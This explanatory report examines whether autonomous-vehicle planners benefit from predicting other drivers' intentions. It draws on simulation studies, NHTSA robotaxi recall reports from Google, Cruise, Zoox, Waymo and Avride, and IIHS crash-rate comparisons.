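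A planner can infer more about a driver when the driver's traits are correlated. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), a preliminary study of the same freeway problem, found that preferred speed was easy to infer because drivers spent most of their time close to it, while traits that determine how a driver reacts to a merging car were harder. When fast drivers were always impolite and followed closely, their speed revealed their other traits, and inference worked nearly as well as perfect knowledge. When the traits were unrelated, the best inference method recovered only about half the possible benefit.

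That possible benefit was large. With unrelated traits and an average of half a hard-braking event per run, perfect knowledge halved the time the car took to reach its lane, saving nine seconds. When the planner instead used that knowledge to drive more gently, taking ten seconds on average, it halved the number of hard-braking events.

The simulations give inference an advantage because the simulated drivers followed the same formulas that the planner used to interpret their behaviour, and the planner had exact data on every position and speed. The planner's performance fell when drivers varied more than it allowed for, but allowing for too much variety reduced it only slightly. A planner should therefore be designed for a wider range of drivers than it is expected to meet.

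The drivers also never crashed, and the automated car could choose only actions that would let it stop if the car ahead braked at 8 m/s². The results thus show what knowing drivers' traits adds to a planner that already has this worst-case safeguard, but not whether that knowledge could replace it.

### Planning with uncertain intentions

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, address the danger of treating a predicted intention as a fact. Their planner learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. It predicts whether each nearby driver will hold her speed, accelerate, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. It then measures its uncertainty about her by the entropy of these predictions:

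$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

H is zero if one action is certain and about 1.6 if all five are equally likely. The planner averages H over nearby drivers, giving closer ones more weight. When it evaluates its own actions in training, it may shift an amount of probability up to this average towards the outcomes worst for it.

Suppose only one driver is nearby, with a 90% chance of holding her speed and a 10% chance of cutting in. H is about 0.33, so the planner prepares for up to a 43% chance that she cuts in. If H is 1 or more, the planner can move all the probability to the worst outcome. The method therefore relies on confident forecasts and plans for the worst case when the forecast is too uncertain.

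The researchers tested it on simulated roads with two, three and four lanes, and counted a run as successful if the automated car completed its task without a collision. They don't report collisions separately.

| Planner | Use of intentions | 2 lanes | 3 lanes | 4 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVCM | None, rule-based | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPPO | None, learned | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| rMAPPO | None, learned | 85% | 91% | 100% |
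| P-DRL | Treats predictions as certain | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| MAPPO-PIS | Treats predictions as certain | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Uncertainty-aware planner | Allows for uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Treating predictions as certain gave no consistent advantage over ignoring drivers' intentions. The new planner, which allowed for uncertainty, had no failures, but neither did the rule-based planner. The new planner drove more smoothly than the rule-based one in all three settings and finished sooner in two. Even if each figure came from 100 runs, a planner with no recorded failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 3%.

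Cheng and colleagues also tested their planner with parts removed. Without predicted intentions, the car was slower. When the planner used predictions but ignored uncertainty, the car kept most of the speed but succeeded less often and drove less smoothly. In this test, predicting intentions mainly made the car faster, while accounting for uncertainty made it safer. The simulated drivers again followed the Intelligent Driver Model and differed only in how erratically they drove and how much space they left when stopped.

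*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a planner using predicted intentions drove more safely and efficiently in simulations. But the planner also has added physical limits and a new way of coordinating lane changes with acceleration, so comparing it with conventional planners doesn't show how much the predicted intentions helped.

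### Inputs and positions under the same planner

None of these experiments compares a learned forecaster of pedal and steering inputs with a learned forecaster of positions using the same planner. The closest comparison is between two simple forecasts in the study by Tran and colleagues. One assumed that each vehicle would hold its speed. The other assumed that it would hold its acceleration, which in effect means that the driver would keep the same pedal input. The constant-acceleration forecast scored lower than the constant-speed forecast in real time (0.739 versus 0.753), but higher when the planner had 30 times as long (0.779 versus 0.761).

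With 50 scenarios each, differences this small don't show that either is better. The comparison also tests only whether assuming a driver will keep her current acceleration helps, not whether a driver model can predict her next decision. A more informative experiment would train two versions of one network on the same recordings. One would output positions, and the other would output acceleration and curvature, then calculate positions from them with the bicycle model. The same planner would then drive using each version's predictions, among simulated drivers who react to the car and sometimes brake hard.

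## What robotaxi crashes and recalls show about misprediction

Robotaxi companies' reports to regulators provide some examples of wrong predictions causing crashes on real roads. Simulations can't show how often this happens. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software files a recall report with NHTSA, often after it has updated the software in its cars. Five cases between 2016 and 2025 involve a wrong prediction about another vehicle. The software was wrong about what a driver would decide in three of them and about how an unusual vehicle would move in the other two.

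### Wrong about a driver's decision

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus running Google's self-driving software was in a wide right-hand lane in Mountain View, California, when it came to sandbags around a storm drain. According to the accident report quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California* (2016), the car stopped while other traffic in the lane passed it and a city bus approached from behind. CBS News reports that the software predicted the bus would yield, and the car pulled out at 2 mph. The bus continued at 15 mph and the car's left front struck its side, but nobody was hurt.

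The software was already predicting how the bus driver would respond to the car's move, but that did not prevent the collision. It also needed a better estimate of how likely this driver was to yield, because the decision to go or wait depends on it. The test driver in the Lexus also wrongly expected the bus to yield. In a statement quoted by Consumer Watchdog, Google suggested that the bus driver had probably assumed the car would stay put. The company then adjusted its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident*.

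The bus driver's control inputs might have given a warning. To stop from 15 mph (6.7 m/s) at a gentle 1 m/s², a bus driver must start braking about 22 m away. If the bus came closer than that without slowing, a planner could have treated that as evidence that it wasn't going to stop. Planning for the worst case, in which the bus doesn't stop, would have been simpler. At 2 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 10 cm, so it could have edged out and still stopped short of the bus.

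The second case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 3 June 2022, one of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes an oncoming car travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this car would turn right into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard mid-turn. The other car left the turning lane, went straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

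The other car's speed was a reason to doubt the prediction. A driver who accepts a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² can take a turn with a 10 m radius at about 6.3 m/s (14 mph). Slowing to that speed from 40 mph within 20 m requires braking at 7 m/s². If the car was within 20 m of the turn and hadn't braked, a planner that calculated the control inputs needed would have given the turn a low probability. Cruise doesn't give the distance or say whether the car was slowing.

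A worst-case planner would have waited before entering the junction, because once inside, the robotaxi risked a crash by stopping if the other car went straight or by continuing if that car turned. A planner that assumed drivers obey lane markings might have entered. Modelling how the other driver would respond to the robotaxi would have helped only if that driver swerved because the robotaxi had stopped, and Cruise gives no reason for the swerve.

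Cruise suspended these left turns and gradually brought them back after a software update on 6 July. It says the update improved prediction and would have prevented the crash. It also says this was the only such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. But one crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about one in 22,000.

In the third case, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, injuring no one. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), if a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software of a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to avoid a collision. Zoox halted all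 driverless operation, resumed it two days later in slower areas, and had updated the software on all its vehicles on public roads by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

Any of the three approaches might have helped here. Drivers often creep out of a driveway to look for a gap, so a good driver model would have treated stopping as likely. The driver may also have stopped because she saw the robotaxi coming, and a planner that modelled how drivers respond to it could have expected that. Under worst-case planning, the robotaxi should have slowed until it could handle the car either continuing or stopping, whatever the driver's reason for stopping. At 45 mph (20 m/s), it would need about 25 m to stop even if it braked at 8 m/s².

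The error was more dangerous because the software assigned high confidence to its wrong prediction. Even a planner that allows for uncertainty, like the one Cheng and colleagues tested, would have had little protection against such an error.

### Wrong about how a vehicle moves

On 23 March 2023, a two-section articulated bus pulled out from a stop in San Francisco in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the robotaxi detected both sections at first, but the rear one then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted the rear section's motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Cruise updated the software within two days.

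Cruise calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The software gave too little weight to visible evidence that the bus was slowing, so a better model of what bus drivers intend would not have fixed the error. The bus driver doesn't seem to have been reacting to the robotaxi, so modelling the driver's response to it would not have helped either. A safe-distance rule would probably have worked if it used the measured position and speed of the bus's rear section, but it would have failed if it relied on the software's mistaken estimate of the bus's motion.

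In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi in that lane came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have mispredicted the motion of a vehicle towed this way. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

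Nobody was driving the pickup, so there was no intention to predict. Converting predicted inputs to positions could even have made the prediction worse, because the bicycle model assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction it points, and a pickup towed at an angle doesn't. A reachable set based on the same model would also have been wrong. A planner could instead have kept its distance from the pickup's measured outline, whichever way the pickup seemed to be heading. Waymo doesn't say what kind of model its software used.

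The second collision also illustrates a risk of running the same software in a whole fleet. If one robotaxi misjudges a strange sight, the others are likely to make the same mistake, whereas another human driver may well judge the sight correctly.

### Recalls in 2026

The 2026 recall closest to these cases came from Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 vehicles that could merge or veer into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there. The company attributes this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" and says software updates fixed the problem by restricting sideways movements and blocking lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict.

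NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation into Avride in May, describes crash videos the agency reviewed. They showed Avride cars changing lanes directly into vehicles beside them and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness". This resembles the wording in Zoox's case, but it describes confidence in the car's own manoeuvre and doesn't mention a wrong prediction about another driver. The Next Web's examples include turning into a van during a lane change, hitting a dumpster and clipping the open door of a parked pickup.

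Better prediction of drivers would probably not have prevented most of these crashes. A dumpster has no driver to predict, and if a van is already alongside, even a simple forecast that it will hold its speed is enough to show that changing lanes will cause a collision. The failure to slow for vehicles entering the lane may have been a prediction error, but the software could also have detected them late, or predicted their motion correctly and planned badly. Avride's remedy is closest to the fourth view, since it limits what the car may do and doesn't depend on a better forecast.

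Other recalls in 2026 had little to do with predicting drivers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) followed an empty car's entry into heavy smoke at a fire. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

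### The cost of braking too readily

Planning for the worst case would probably have prevented more of the five earlier collisions than predicting inputs or modelling responses would have. But these cases are a biased sample, because each began with a collision that a more cautious car might have avoided.

Companies have also recalled software that braked too readily. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes a recall after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles and were hurt. One of the problems was that the software could react "overcautiously" and brake harder than necessary when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. Cruise reported a similar risk from unexpected braking in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

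A planner that brakes for everything a cyclist could do may avoid a collision in front but cause one behind. Waymo's simulated reference driver took 1.4 seconds to respond when the car ahead braked hard, and a motorcyclist following closely may not have that long. A worst-case planner can reduce this risk by slowing early and gently when a car creeps out of a driveway some distance ahead, but this is less useful when a cyclist appears beside the robotaxi.

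### How common are such crashes?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published the most detailed independent comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers rarely report to the police, so the researchers read every description and kept only the 159 of 736 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

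Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for its cars. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only two crashes.

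Waymo has published a longer record, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Both comparisons leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of fault. The table gives Waymo's figures for several kinds of injury crash.

| Kind of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
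|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

A planner most needs to predict what other drivers will do at intersections and during lane changes. Waymo's cars had 27 injury crashes of these two kinds, or about one every 10 million miles. That rate is an upper limit on how often mispredictions caused such crashes, but mispredictions may also have led to other kinds. For example, a car that brakes hard because of a wrong prediction may be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues' data include 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, and in 13 of them the other vehicle ran into the Waymo car.

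Waymo's low totals could have causes other than good prediction. A robotaxi never drives drunk, tired or distracted, and its sensors cover every direction at once. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the 64 crashes the IIHS researchers examined were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Crash rates also depend on how often the planner recovers from prediction errors. Suppose one company's software makes 100 dangerous prediction errors per million miles and its planner recovers from 99% of them. Another company's software makes only ten, but its planner recovers from 90%. Both companies would have one crash per million miles from prediction errors.

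Looking at who was to blame doesn't isolate prediction errors either. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23 of the 159 crashes, but some of those had nothing to do with prediction. A wrong prediction can also contribute to a crash that is mostly another driver's fault. The police report on Cruise's 2022 crash put most of the blame on the speeding driver, although Cruise's software had mispredicted where that driver would go.

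A company could separate the causes of a crash by replaying it in simulation and giving the planner the other vehicle's recorded motion, as the nuPlan study did with its "oracle". If the simulated car still crashed, a better forecast would not have been enough. If it avoided the crash, the company could test whether a driver model or a worst-case rule would also have prevented it. Companies have the recordings and software to do this, while outside researchers usually have only a short written description of the crash.

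### What the companies leave out

Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted at least part of nearly all the crash descriptions, and some of them entirely. The recall reports are more detailed, but Waymo doesn't say where its software expected the towed pickup to go, and Zoox doesn't say what path its robotaxi chose. Neither company gives the probabilities its software assigned to other outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast left out what actually happened or the planner gave it too little weight.

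Companies also have an interest in how they present a crash. Cruise said that in its 2022 crash, the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. Cruise filed the recall report after NHTSA suggested doing so. The report doesn't mention any injuries, but Claims Journal (2023) reports that the crash injured two people. NHTSA's public summaries aren't necessarily independent accounts either. In its letter about the articulated-bus recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), NHTSA restates the defect and asks Cruise to check the wording against its own records.

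A company's statement that an error won't recur also needs checking. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that passed stopped school buses, Waymo says it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that recall. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record. These were failures to follow a traffic rule rather than wrong predictions about drivers, but Cruise's assurances that its two prediction errors would not recur also rested on its own analysis. Cruise's crashes were so rare that a few months without another would have proved little.
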